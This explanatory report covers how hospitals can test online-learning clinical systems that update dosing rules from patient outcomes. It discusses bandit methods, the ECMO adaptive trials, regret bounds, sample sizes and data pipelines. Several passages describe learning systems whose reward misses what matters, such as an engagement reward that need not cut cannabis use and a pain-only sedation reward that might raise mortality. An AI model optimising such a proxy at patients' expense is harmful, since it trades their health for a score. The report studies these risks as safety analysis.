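# Testing online-learning clinical systems before live use in hospitals

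## What is an online-learning clinical system, and what should a first test of it show?

An online-learning clinical system is software that recommends or chooses care for patients and changes its own decision rule as their outcomes come in. Such a system might pick the starting dose of a drug, record whether the dose worked, and shift its later choices towards doses that have worked better. With most medical AI, by contrast, developers train the software on old records and stop changing its decision rule before they install it. Testing an online-learning system poses an unusual problem because the software has to act on patients in order to improve, so its decision rule changes during the test. The first live test is usually a proof of concept, a small study of whether the system works safely enough in its intended setting to justify a larger trial.

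### Locked models, batch updates and online learning

A locked model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training, do not change during use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, adds in its glossary that a locked model gives the same output every time for the same input. One hospital example is Viz.AI's software, which analyses CT scans for signs of stroke. Only the manufacturer can modify the algorithm, and must manually verify and validate each change (Zagoudis, 2019). In December 2024, Healthcare Dive still described the AI devices on the US market as unable to adapt over time.

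FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, splits adaptation into a learning stage, in which the algorithm learns from new cases how its behaviour should change, and an updating stage, in which the changed version goes into use. A batch update separates the two stages by applying changes from accumulated data at set intervals, which gives someone a chance to check each change first. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from patient care, Oralytics, an app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush well. The trial recruited 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles. Once a week the algorithm revised its rule for sending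 prompts, and staff reviewed a dashboard every day between revisions.

Online learning is any updating of a decision rule from new outcomes while the system is in use, so updating in weekly batches still counts. In the fastest systems the two stages run together, and each outcome changes the rule before the next patient arrives. Hospitals tried this long before it was called AI. In the 1980s a study in Michigan compared conventional care with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, and assigned patients using the randomised play-the-winner rule. The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that holds some for each treatment. The ball drawn decides the next patient's treatment, a success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and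 Sabuncu, 2025) points to a second precedent in early-phase drug trials, which have for some thirty years used each patient's response to adjust the next patient's assignment.

Regulators still treat online-learning systems as a special case. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, covers machine-learning devices in general but warns that adaptive models may require considerations it does not cover.

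### The learning loop on one ward

Suppose that a ward treats 200 eligible patients a year with a drug that can start at either of two doses. Dose A succeeds in 60% of patients and dose B in 70%, where success is a yes-or-no result that the ward records. Nobody on the ward knows these percentages. A system has to choose a dose for each patient on arrival, and so far it has seen 6 successes in 10 patients on A and 7 in 10 on B. For the next patient the loop runs like this:

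1. The system reads the patient's features from the record: age, weight, kidney function and so on.
2. Its policy, the rule that turns what is known about a patient into an action or a probability of each action, produces the action probabilities. One common method, Thompson sampling, gives each dose with the probability that it is the better one on the evidence so far. If the system began with no view about either dose, that comes to 0.67 for B and 0.33 for A.
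3. The system draws an action at those odds and stores the probability along with it, because later analysis will need both. The draw happens to fall on A.
4. The ward gives dose A and records the outcome, a failure.
5. The system converts the outcome into a reward, the number it tries to increase. Here a success counts 1 and a failure 0.
6. The algorithm updates. Dose A now has 6 successes in 11, the probability that B is better rises to 0.75, and the next patient will receive B at those new odds.

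Step 5 is often harder than it looks on this ward. In MiWaves, a second trial that Trella and colleagues describe, the app was for young adults who wanted help to cut down on cannabis, and the reward was their engagement with the app and its prompts. An algorithm can fully succeed at raising engagement without reducing cannabis use.

The draw in step 3 was exploration, meaning that the system chose an action other than its current best guess to learn that action's effect. Exploration can mean that fewer patients are treated successfully. The ward could expect 140 successes a year if every patient received B, 120 if every patient received A, and 130 if a coin decided. Statisticians call the shortfall from the best possible policy "regret", so the coin's regret is 10 successes a year. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can observe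 regret in a real deployment, because that would require already knowing the best policy.

The system has to try different doses because doctors see only the outcome of the dose each patient received. A patient who failed on A might have done well on B, or might have failed on that too, and no later test can show which. In the notation of *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, a patient with features *x* receives action *a*, and the data then contain the reward *r*(*x*, *a*) but no reward for any other action. Software that reads scans for stroke has less of this problem, because each scan has one right answer, which doctors can often establish later whatever the software's output was. The 200 patients on the dosing ward have 400 possible outcomes, two for each patient, and half of these will never be known.

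For this reason, a system that never explores can go wrong permanently. One such rule tries each dose once and then always gives the dose with the better success rate. There is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the first patient on A does well and the first on B does badly. B's success rate is then zero, while A's can never fall to zero because it already has one success, so every later patient gets A. More patients do not help, because none of them receives B.

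The ward's problem is a contextual bandit. The learner chooses one action per decision from the patient's current features and sees only that action's outcome. If patients with weak kidneys did better on A, a contextual bandit could learn separate odds for them. Full reinforcement learning begins when decisions about the same patient build on one another. If the system revises the dose every day, Monday's dose changes Tuesday's blood results, which affect Tuesday's choice. The policy then has to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the whole stay, *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₕ, where *H* is the number of decisions. A dose that looks poor on Tuesday may be right because of what it makes possible on Friday. Gazi and colleagues define the contextual bandit as the special case in which *H* equals one, but many authors use "reinforcement learning" for both.

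### What exactly is on trial

A test on this ward could evaluate the current policy, the learning procedure that will produce later policies, or how the system and the clinicians behave together. A good result for one is little evidence about the others.

Today's policy is the easiest to evaluate. A rule frozen when it gives B with probability 0.75 should yield about 135 successes in 200 patients, and an ordinary trial could estimate that figure. But the rule will have changed by the next patient, so the estimate describes a version the ward no longer uses.

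A hospital that adopts an online-learning system would be adopting a learning procedure. Gazi and colleagues define this algorithm separately from the policy, as the specification of how the policy changes as data accumulate. Two wards that install identical software can have opposite policies a few weeks later because they treated different patients. After ten patients on each dose, the worse dose has better observed results about 24% of the time. Each ward is therefore only one run of the procedure, and finding a good policy there is weak evidence that the procedure reliably finds good policies.

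Clinicians also affect the results. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) uses the term "joint human–AI policy" because doctors and nurses may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation. Suppose the system has settled on B for everyone and the doctors switch a third of patients to A. The ward gets about 133 successes instead of 140. If the record shows the dose the system recommended but not the one the nurse gave, B's apparent success rate falls from 70% to about 67%, and the system uses that incorrect rate in its next update.

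Rosenthal and colleagues would count the models, users, screens, workflow and update mechanism together as the intervention. They hold that nobody needs to evaluate the parts separately as long as patient outcomes show whether the whole system is working. That seems reasonable for a system in routine use, but it is less convincing for a first test. A disappointing result could come from a bad policy, an algorithm that learns too slowly or doctors who ignored the screen, and each problem needs a different fix.

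### Zhao's evidence ladder

Zhao's September 2026 paper arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy on six rungs. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. The right-hand column applies each rung to the dosing ward.

| Rung | Zhao's question, in short | On the dosing ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Is the decision problem true to clinical reality? | Is "success" the outcome that matters to these patients? |
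| 2. Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Did similar patients receive both doses, and does the record show why? |
| 3. Estimation | Does the new policy improve expected outcomes? | How many successes would it have had among past patients? |
| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible change? | Does B still win among older patients, or after a change in practice? |
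| 5. Prospective study | Does the system help in the real workflow? | What happens with the patients now on the ward? |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does the value last after launch? | Will anyone notice, and act, when the patients change? |

On the fifth rung, Zhao wants evidence to progress through replay and simulation, validation at other sites, a silent trial (the system runs on current patients, but the clinicians treating them can't see its output), limited decision support, and controlled evaluation. A proof of concept belongs at limited decision support, where clinicians see the recommendation and real patients receive the dose, but there are too few patients to judge effectiveness. Zhao also asks researchers to state the highest rung their study has reached, so that readers don't mistake a simulation result for clinical validation.

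The ladder is one researcher's synthesis, from a narrative review of a field that mostly trains policies on fixed records, and it fits a locked policy better than a learning one. Rungs two to four assume a fixed candidate policy that can be scored. An online-learning system has a starting policy and a procedure for changing it, and only the starting policy can pass those rungs in the usual way. The sixth rung also has to be addressed before launch, because a system that updates after every patient raises questions about monitoring and rollback in the first week of its first test.

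### What a proof of concept can establish

There is guidance for small live studies, though it is not specific to learning systems. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to report on clinical utility at small scale, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. They compare this stage to the first two phases of drug testing, and they list continuous learning among the factors that make evaluation difficult.

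A first test should check technical function before anything else, and a learning system can fail in more ways than a locked one. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes an app-based trial in which the algorithm counts as broken if the model fails to run at an update or returns unreasonable estimates. Faults can also lie outside the algorithm. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the change was not passed to the algorithm, and one participant received the option meant for another. The result was a misplaced prompt, but on the dosing ward the same fault would give one patient another patient's dose. A proof of concept should show that the right action reaches the right patient, that every update either works or fails harmlessly, that the database stores each action probability, and that a fallback takes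 over when the system crashes. MiWaves fell back on a coin toss between prompt and no prompt, but a ward's usual dose would be a more sensible fallback.

A first test can also provide limited evidence of short-term safety. If a proof of concept includes 40 patients, about ten weeks' worth on this ward, and none comes to serious harm, the hospital can rule out a serious-harm rate of one in five but not one in twenty, because 40 patients without an event are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

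A study of this size may measure staff acceptance better than anything else. Researchers can record how often clinicians follow the recommendation, how long they take and what reasons they give for refusing. Forty decisions are enough to show that nobody trusts the system, or that the recommendation regularly appears after the nurse has drawn up the drug.

On effectiveness, no one should expect a first test to show more than a signal of benefit. Even if a study with 20 patients on each dose found exactly the true ten-point difference in favour of B, the 95% interval would run from 19 points in favour of A to 39 in favour of B. After a full year, with 100 patients on each dose, it would still run from 3 points in favour of A to 23 in favour of B. So the study cannot establish that B is the better dose. It is even less able to settle which kinds of patient do better on A, how the learning procedure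 will behave over several years, or whether the results would hold in another hospital.

The ECMO trials show how much a signal can differ from a finding. The Michigan study ended in controversy, and *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) attributes its failure to the high variability of the play-the-winner rule. A later British trial enrolled 185 patients and kept the allocation equal throughout. Treatment succeeded in 65 of 93 patients on ECMO and 38 of 92 on conventional care, a difference of 29 percentage points, which is nearly three times the difference between dose A and dose B.

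## What can happen to patients while a system is still learning?

While a system is learning, some patients get a worse treatment than they could have had, because nobody yet knows which treatment is worse. On the dosing ward, where dose A succeeds in 60% of patients and dose B in 70%, giving ten patients A instead of B causes one extra failure on average. Statisticians can roughly estimate the number of extra failures. It is much harder to put an upper limit on the harm from a rare reaction, or from a reward that leaves out something that matters to patients.

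### The price of finding the better dose

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins published a lower bound on the cost of learning, the first of its kind for bandits with a known type of outcome, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). It covers any learner that does well in the long run whatever the true success rates are. Out of *T* patients, such a learner has to give the worse dose to at least about

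ln(*T*) / KL(0.6, 0.7)

of them. Here ln is the natural logarithm. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily outcomes can tell two success rates apart. When it is small, a run of results on A looks much like a run from a dose as good as B, and the learner needs many patients to see the difference. For the ward,

KL(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226.

With 1,000 patients, ln(*T*) is about 6.91, so about 306 patients receive dose A. Their chance of success is 10 percentage points lower than on the better dose, which makes about 31 extra failures over the five years that the ward needs to treat 1,000 people. Because the number on A grows logarithmically, it would rise only to 408 with 10,000 patients.

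The bound is asymptotic: it holds as the number of patients grows without limit, so at hospital scale it is only a guide. For the ward's 200 patients in one year, the formula puts 235 patients on dose A, more than the ward has, while a coin toss would put only about 100 on it. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) warns that the bound gives little information over a limited period when two options are close.

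| Over 1,000 patients | Patients on dose A | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets B | 0 | 0 |
| A learner at the Lai–Robbins figure | 306 | 31 |
| Equal-split trial | 500 | 50 |
| Everyone gets A | 1,000 | 100 |

Giving everyone B would be best, but the ward's doctors don't know that. If they happen to favour A and nobody tests the habit, the ward has 100 extra failures that no one notices. A locked model that had learned the habit from old records would lead to the same extra failures. So the fair comparison is between a learning system and what the ward would otherwise do. On these figures, the learning system leads to fewer extra failures than either an equal-split trial or an untested habit.

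In *A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials* (2018), Varatharajah, Berry and colleagues replayed records from the International Stroke Trial, which had compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither in 19,435 patients. They reported a 73% gain over random assignment in the share of patients who got the most suitable treatment. But each patient had received only one treatment, so the result depends on an estimate of which treatment would have suited them best.

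A method that does well on average can also give many more patients the worse treatment in some trials. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of 200 patients with success rates of 25% and 35%, the same ten-point gap as on the ward. Thompson sampling, the ward's method, achieved nearly the highest possible number of successes on average. Yet in about 14% of trials it gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one, compared with about 7% of trials when a coin toss decided the treatment. When the gap was twenty points, this happened much less often with Thompson sampling than with a coin toss.

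Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, argue that over a fixed number of patients it can pay to accept a small risk of getting stuck on the wrong option, because removing that risk entirely takes constant exploration. Their rule always gives the treatment with the best score, but it pads each record with imaginary results:

score = (successes + α) / (patients + β).

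With α and β both at 5, if dose B fails in its only patient, it scores 5/6, or 83%, instead of zero. If A then succeeds in four of its first six patients, it scores 9/11, or 82%, and the system tries B again. In simulations, well-tuned versions of this method matched or beat Thompson sampling. That is a good reason for a company that runs thousands of experiments to use it, but a hospital runs its system only once. If that run gets stuck on A, there will be ten extra failures in every hundred patients for as long as the system stays on.

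### Late outcomes, rare harms and irreversible errors

So far, each outcome has been known before the next patient arrived. If outcomes took 90 days to assess, about 49 more patients would start treatment before the first result came in, and with even odds, about half of them would get A. Robertson and colleagues report that a delay barely affects a trial's power to detect a difference if more than 60% of the outcomes are known when recruitment ends. Even then, patients treated during the wait would not benefit from the results still pending.

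The effect of delayed outcomes on a system's learning depends on whether new patients resemble earlier ones. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that see outcomes only at the end of each batch, and gives three as a typical number of rounds in clinical trials. If patients' features are independent draws from one stable bell-shaped distribution, a handful of batches does nearly as well as updating after every patient. If patients' features can change arbitrarily, the number of batches has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of patients to do as well. Three rounds might therefore be enough for a ward with a stable mix of patients but not for one during an epidemic.

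Rare harms are a worse problem, because the learner may have no data on them. Suppose that B also kills one patient in 200 through a reaction that A never causes, and that these deaths are among B's 30% of failures. The reward counts a death as 0, like any other failure, so B still scores 0.70 against A's 0.60 and the system keeps moving patients to B. The designers could subtract 20 points for every such death, which would lower B's expected reward to 0.60, level with A's. But there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients on B die this way, in which case the penalty never applies and B still appears better than A. If one does, B's average falls to about 0.50, well below its expected reward, and the system shifts sharply toward A.

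Regret also sums failures across patients as if they were interchangeable. A system can do badly with its first hundred patients and still have an excellent average after ten thousand, even though the later successes go to other people. When decisions about one patient build on one another, an early mistake may rule out any later success. If one dose destroys the patient's kidneys, no later decision can restore them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too damaging, which may be reasonable for a shopping website but not for a hospital.

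### When the reward leaves out the harm

A system can also learn its task well and still harm patients if its reward measures the wrong thing. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, looked for this problem in past records of 47,144 intensive-care stays. They trained two policies to suggest hourly doses of opioids, the sedative propofol and two other kinds of sedative. One policy's reward counted only pain, while the other's also counted whether the patient died by 30 days after discharge, with ten times as much weight on death as on pain.

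Neither policy was used to treat patients. The researchers set aside a fifth of the stays and measured how closely the doctors' actual doses in them matched each policy's suggestions. Closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain, but mortality was higher with closer agreement with the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119) and lower with closer agreement with the joint policy (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. For them, the pain-only policy suggested more opioid and less propofol, and the joint policy did the reverse.

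The severity of patients' illness could by itself explain both correlations, so they don't show that the pain-only policy would have killed people. That policy tended to suggest the kind of dosing that doctors already give to the sickest patients, who die more often whatever they receive. The joint policy moved away from that dosing, so doctors would agree with it less often for patients who later died. Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge this kind of confounding and call their findings preliminary and the effects modest.

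The comparison shows that changing the reward altered the suggested treatment of frail patients, and that pain scores alone would not have revealed the difference. An online-learning system with the pain-only reward would receive pain scores every hour, but deaths after discharge would never affect its reward. It could therefore become more confident in a policy that was shortening patients' lives.

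### Learning inside trials since 1933

Statisticians proposed learning on patients long before software could do it. In 1933 William Thompson proposed the sampling rule that the dosing ward uses, but medicine made little use of it for most of the next 79 years. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that for yes-or-no outcomes the rule achieves the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run.

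The Michigan ECMO trial is the best-known early attempt to adjust the odds of receiving each treatment as results came in. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) studied newborns whose lungs were failing and whose risk of death they put at 80% or more. They already believed that ECMO saved lives and did not want to withhold it from half the babies. The play-the-winner urn they used to adjust the odds suited the disease because the result was usually clear within days.

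The urn started with one ball for each treatment. The first baby was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional treatment and died. Each result added an ECMO ball, so the odds for the third baby were three to one in favor of ECMO. Every later draw was also for ECMO, and two more babies received it after the draws ended. In all, 11 babies received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment.

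Critics objected that nobody can compare two treatments with a control group of one baby. Ware (1989) recounts in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that they also pointed out that that baby had been the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with the same condition survived on a modified form of conventional care.

The tiny control group was a predictable result of the design. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment always failed, every baby would add an ECMO ball, and there would be a 36% chance that the first ten draws included at most one control. Starting with three balls for each treatment would have cut that chance to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues later wrote that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

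The trial's reward was also flawed, because the urn gained an ECMO ball once a baby's lungs had recovered, and a later death could not affect the odds of assigning ECMO. Three of the 11 babies counted as survivors died later. One had bled into the brain while on ECMO, and the other two had conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before treatment began.

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals thought the evidence for ECMO was too weak to justify routine use, so they ran a second trial. They assigned babies to ECMO or conventional treatment with equal odds until four babies had died in one group, then gave all later babies the other treatment. By that point, 6 of 10 babies had survived on conventional treatment and 9 of 9 on ECMO. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

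In a published reply to Ware, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the evidence for ECMO was already ample and that randomising these babies had been unethical. The four deaths strengthen his argument. But Ware's team had expected only 20% of babies to survive on conventional treatment, based on their own hospitals' records and other reports, and 60% did. Berry replied that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker. Even so, the episode shows that past records can be a very poor guide to what would happen without a new treatment.

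Later trials confirmed that ECMO was better. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review of four trials in which 77% of newborns survived with ECMO and 44% without. The Michigan team had planned its trial around survival rates of 90% and 10%. By using an urn, the team assigned more newborns to the better treatment but got no usable estimate of the size of the benefit. Robertson and colleagues largely blame the controversy for the scarcity of such trials over the next 20 years.

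Dose-finding has had a less troubled history. Early drug trials often look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and one way to find it is the continual reassessment method. It starts with a guess at how the risk of a severe reaction rises with the dose. Each patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target, and each result updates the estimated risk at every dose.

Suppose the target is a 25% risk, and the investigators consider three equally likely possibilities for a new drug:

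| If the drug is | Risk at dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Moderate | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Harsh | 10% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

Dose 3 has an average risk of 27%, the closest to the target, so the first patient gets it (in practice, investigators often start lower). If that patient has a severe reaction, the probability that the drug is harsh rises from 33% to 56%. The estimated risk rises to 34% at dose 3 and 18% at dose 2. Dose 2 is now closer to the target, so the next patient gets it. The estimate for dose 4 also rises, from 45% to 54%, although nobody has taken it.

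Continual reassessment is much safer than ordinary trial and error because researchers can learn about a dangerous dose without giving it to anyone. Rosenthal and colleagues cite it as a precedent for medical AI and stress the ethical appeal of never giving a patient a treatment already known to be inferior. The precedent is limited, though, because the method relies on the fact that higher doses of a drug nearly always cause more side effects. In the dosing ward, there is no such rule for predicting whether patients with weak kidneys do better on A. Rosenthal and colleagues also concede that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits in high-risk uses such as surgical robots, or where no human oversees the system.

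### Equipoise and changing odds

Equipoise is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and it is the usual justification for letting chance decide what a patient receives. Theoretical equipoise is an individual investigator's uncertainty. Clinical equipoise, an idea that Ware and others credit to Benjamin Freedman, is disagreement among experts, which can continue after a particular doctor has formed a view.

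One objection to adaptive allocation is that it is incompatible with the individual version. Once the ward's system gives B with probability 0.75, its operators have evidence that B is better, yet one patient in four still gets A. When the probability reaches 0.95, one patient in twenty still gets a dose that is very probably worse. Ware preferred an abrupt switch partly to avoid a long period like this. Ware reports that some statisticians would keep the odds constant for as long as randomising is ethical at all, and regard a gradual change as an inadequate response to evidence that one treatment is better.

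The defence of uneven allocation is that an equal-split trial with the same evidence would give A to half its patients. Robertson and colleagues add that allocation odds do not represent the medical profession's opinion. Experts can still disagree about a treatment when one trial's results favour it, so uneven odds do not in themselves violate clinical equipoise.

Both sides have to decide how much evidence is enough. After the first 19 babies in the Harvard trial, a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Ware calculated a probability of 1% or less that ECMO was the worse treatment, and he found further randomisation ethically hard to defend. His position is hard to disagree with when the outcome is death, but a hospital choosing between two ordinary doses could reasonably wait longer.

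Whether adapting is worthwhile also depends on how many people outside the trial will be treated according to its result. Over 1,000 patients, the Lai–Robbins figure is 19 fewer failures than an equal split. If another 10,000 patients then receive whichever dose wins, choosing the wrong one would mean 1,000 fewer successes among them. A design that raised the chance of that error by two percentage points would therefore lose 20 successes on average, cancelling the benefit. For a disease so rare that most of the patients who will ever have it are in the trial, adapting is the better choice by this calculation.

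An online-learning system may also have no planned end. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) explains that a rule can be optimal in the long run only if it keeps trying every treatment indefinitely. Equipoise about two doses will end at some point, and after that, continued exploration means knowingly giving some patients the worse one. It seems more defensible to fix a stopping point before treating the first patient, as Ware's team did with its limit of four deaths, and to accept that the system may then miss a later change in which dose is better.

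### Restricting the system's choices

The simplest protection is to let the system choose only among treatments that doctors would accept for that patient. The dosing ward already does this, since its doctors use both doses, and the worst the system can do is give everyone dose A. If it could also choose a dose three times as high, nobody could say in advance how bad the harm could get.

But a list of acceptable actions does not correct a bad reward. In the sedation study, the training penalised both policies for straying from doctors' doses. Both stayed close to those doses on average, but they still differed in how they treated the frailest patients. A series of acceptable doses can also add up to an unacceptable total, and a treatment that is fine for most patients may be wrong for someone whose allergy is missing from the record. The list also prevents the system from discovering a better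 treatment that is not on it.

Some mathematical methods keep a learner within safety limits that are unknown at the start. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the most relevant of these assume that the learner begins with a policy known to be safe, that it can observe how unsafe its actions are, and that it periodically returns to a fresh start. A hospital may have a safe policy, its usual dose, but it cannot return a patient to a fresh start.

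### Asking a doctor about unfamiliar cases

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) propose that the system should ask for help. They explain why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the learner cannot tell them apart, and a single wrong choice is permanent.

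In the 2024 model, the system receives a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The system tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all its decisions, which is the chance of getting through them all without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's product minus the system's.

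Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each decision sets a much stricter standard than averaging them. A doctor who avoids catastrophe in 99.99% of decisions has about a 90% chance of making 1,000 decisions without one. A system that avoids catastrophe in 99.9% of decisions has about a 37% chance. The difference per decision is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would barely affect an ordinary measure of average regret.

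To know when to ask, the system relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action for one patient is copied to another, the loss in safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between them:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x′*‖.

Here *x* is the new patient, *x′* an earlier one, π the mentor's policy and μ the probability of avoiding catastrophe. If a doctor chose dose A for a 61-year-old, copying that choice for a similar 62-year-old should be nearly as safe. Copying it for a premature baby might be much less safe, so the system should ask the doctor.

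Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any algorithm that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of cases is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They then assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules simple enough to learn from examples. Under that assumption, both the regret and the share of cases in which the system asks for help fall towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The 2025 paper extends the approach to systems that also pursue a reward and whose actions have lasting effects.

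These guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. On the dosing ward, no doctor knows that B is better. If the mentor habitually prescribes A, the system can meet the guarantee by prescribing A forever. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier work by Kosoy in which a learner can surpass its mentor, but that result assumes a finite list of hypotheses about the world and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Asking for help can protect patients from disasters that doctors know how to avoid, but it does not replace exploration for finding out which of two accepted treatments works better.

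The model also assumes one mentor with a fixed policy who answers whenever the system asks, whereas a ward has several doctors who work in shifts and disagree. The guarantee improves slowly. In the 2025 paper, total regret over *T* decisions can grow as fast as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a case. With three features, such as age, weight and kidney function, the guaranteed average regret per decision falls only in inverse proportion to the eighth root of *T*, so halving it takes 256 times as many decisions. A ward that makes the same number of decisions each year would need another 255 years to halve its first-year guarantee, though this is a worst-case bound and a real system might do far better.

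## Why is it hard for a hospital to supply the patients, data and staff?

The dosing ward treats only 200 eligible patients a year, so it would need about three and a half years to find out reliably whether dose B is better than dose A. That estimate assumes that every patient takes part, every outcome reaches the database and every doctor gives the assigned dose. In practice, some patients decline, some outcomes go missing and doctors change some of the doses. These problems lengthen the trial, and missing outcomes or changed doses can also lead a learning system to favour the worse dose.

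### How many patients the ward would need

A standard formula gives the number of patients in each of two equal groups:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so if the doses were equally good, one trial in twenty would still report a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that the trial detects a real difference of the expected size. For the ward,

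*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

Two groups of 353 patients make 706 in total. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

When doctors override the system's suggestions, the difference in success rates between the trial's two groups shrinks, so the trial needs more patients. Suppose the system has settled on treatment B, a control group gets treatment A, and doctors give A to 30% of the patients for whom the system suggested B. Success in the system's group drops from 70% to 67%, and the difference between the groups falls from 10 points to 7. The trial then needs about 1,480 patients, which takes more than seven years.

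| What the trial compares | Success rates | Patients | Years on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for everyone against A for everyone | 70% and 60% | 706 | 3.5 |
| The same, but doctors switch 30% of the B group to A | 67% and 60% | 1,480 | 7.4 |
| The same, but doctors switch 30% of each group to the other dose | 67% and 63% | 4,450 | 22 |
| B for everyone against a ward that gives each dose to half its patients | 70% and 65% | 2,750 | 14 |

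A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system would care most about the last comparison, because the ward's doctors already use both doses. Fourteen years is optimistic, since it assumes the system has found the better dose before the trial starts. A system that was still learning would give some patients dose A, which would reduce the difference to less than five points.

If a third of patients decline to take part, the simplest trial in the table takes over five years instead of three and a half. Ten similar hospitals could recruit 706 patients in about four months, but they would have to connect the system to ten sets of records and decide what to share. A single learner for all ten would learn quickly, but this relies on the assumption that patients in one hospital respond like similar patients in another. Using a separate learner for each hospital would avoid that assumption but leave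 each learner with data from only 200 patients a year.

### From the bedside to the update

Most of this arithmetic does not apply to a proof of concept with 40 patients, because it does not try to show which dose is better. It still needs a working way to get data from each patient's bedside into the system's next update. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Stanford built to run predictive models on its live medical records. The team tested it on 12 locked models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, and hid the predictions from doctors. A dosing system would need everything that DEPLOYR has, plus data on the treatment each patient received.

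The path begins with a trigger that starts the model. In DEPLOYR, the trigger can be a doctor's click, such as signing an order, or a timer that runs the model on a whole unit about every 15 minutes. On the dosing ward, the trigger has to come after the patient's kidney results arrive and before the doctor chooses a dose.

The system then has to read the patient's features. Stanford's researchers trained their models on a research database, a processed copy of the medical record. A live model reads the record itself, where the same item may have a different name or format, so the team had to write a mapping between the two. All 12 models did worse on live patients than on past ones. For the sodium test, the chance that the model ranked a random abnormal result above a random normal one, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 0.79 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. Corbin and colleagues suggest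 that possible causes include faulty mappings, changes in the data over time, and items in the database that were not yet available when the live model made its prediction. They also found that the models did better for patients with more features on record, and suggest withholding predictions when too many are missing. A learning system that withheld those predictions would learn nothing about patients with sparse records.

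Hospitals usually record the order for a drug and its administration separately. The two can differ because the patient may refuse the drug or be away for a scan when the nurse comes round. The system therefore has to learn from the record of administration.

Outcomes may also be missing, often for reasons connected with the treatment. Suppose B works faster than A, so that 40% of the patients who do well on B go home before the ward takes the measurement that counts as success. For 100 patients on B, the database then holds 42 successes instead of 70, along with 30 failures, which gives a success rate of 58%. If nobody on A leaves early, A's rate is still 60%, and the system will gradually shift patients to A, the worse dose.

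Some outcomes happen only after discharge. DEPLOYR stores each prediction with the patient's identifier and the time, and a second program looks for the outcome later. That program has to wait 30 days to find out whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days. It would count a patient who went to a different hospital as not having returned, unless the two hospitals shared records.

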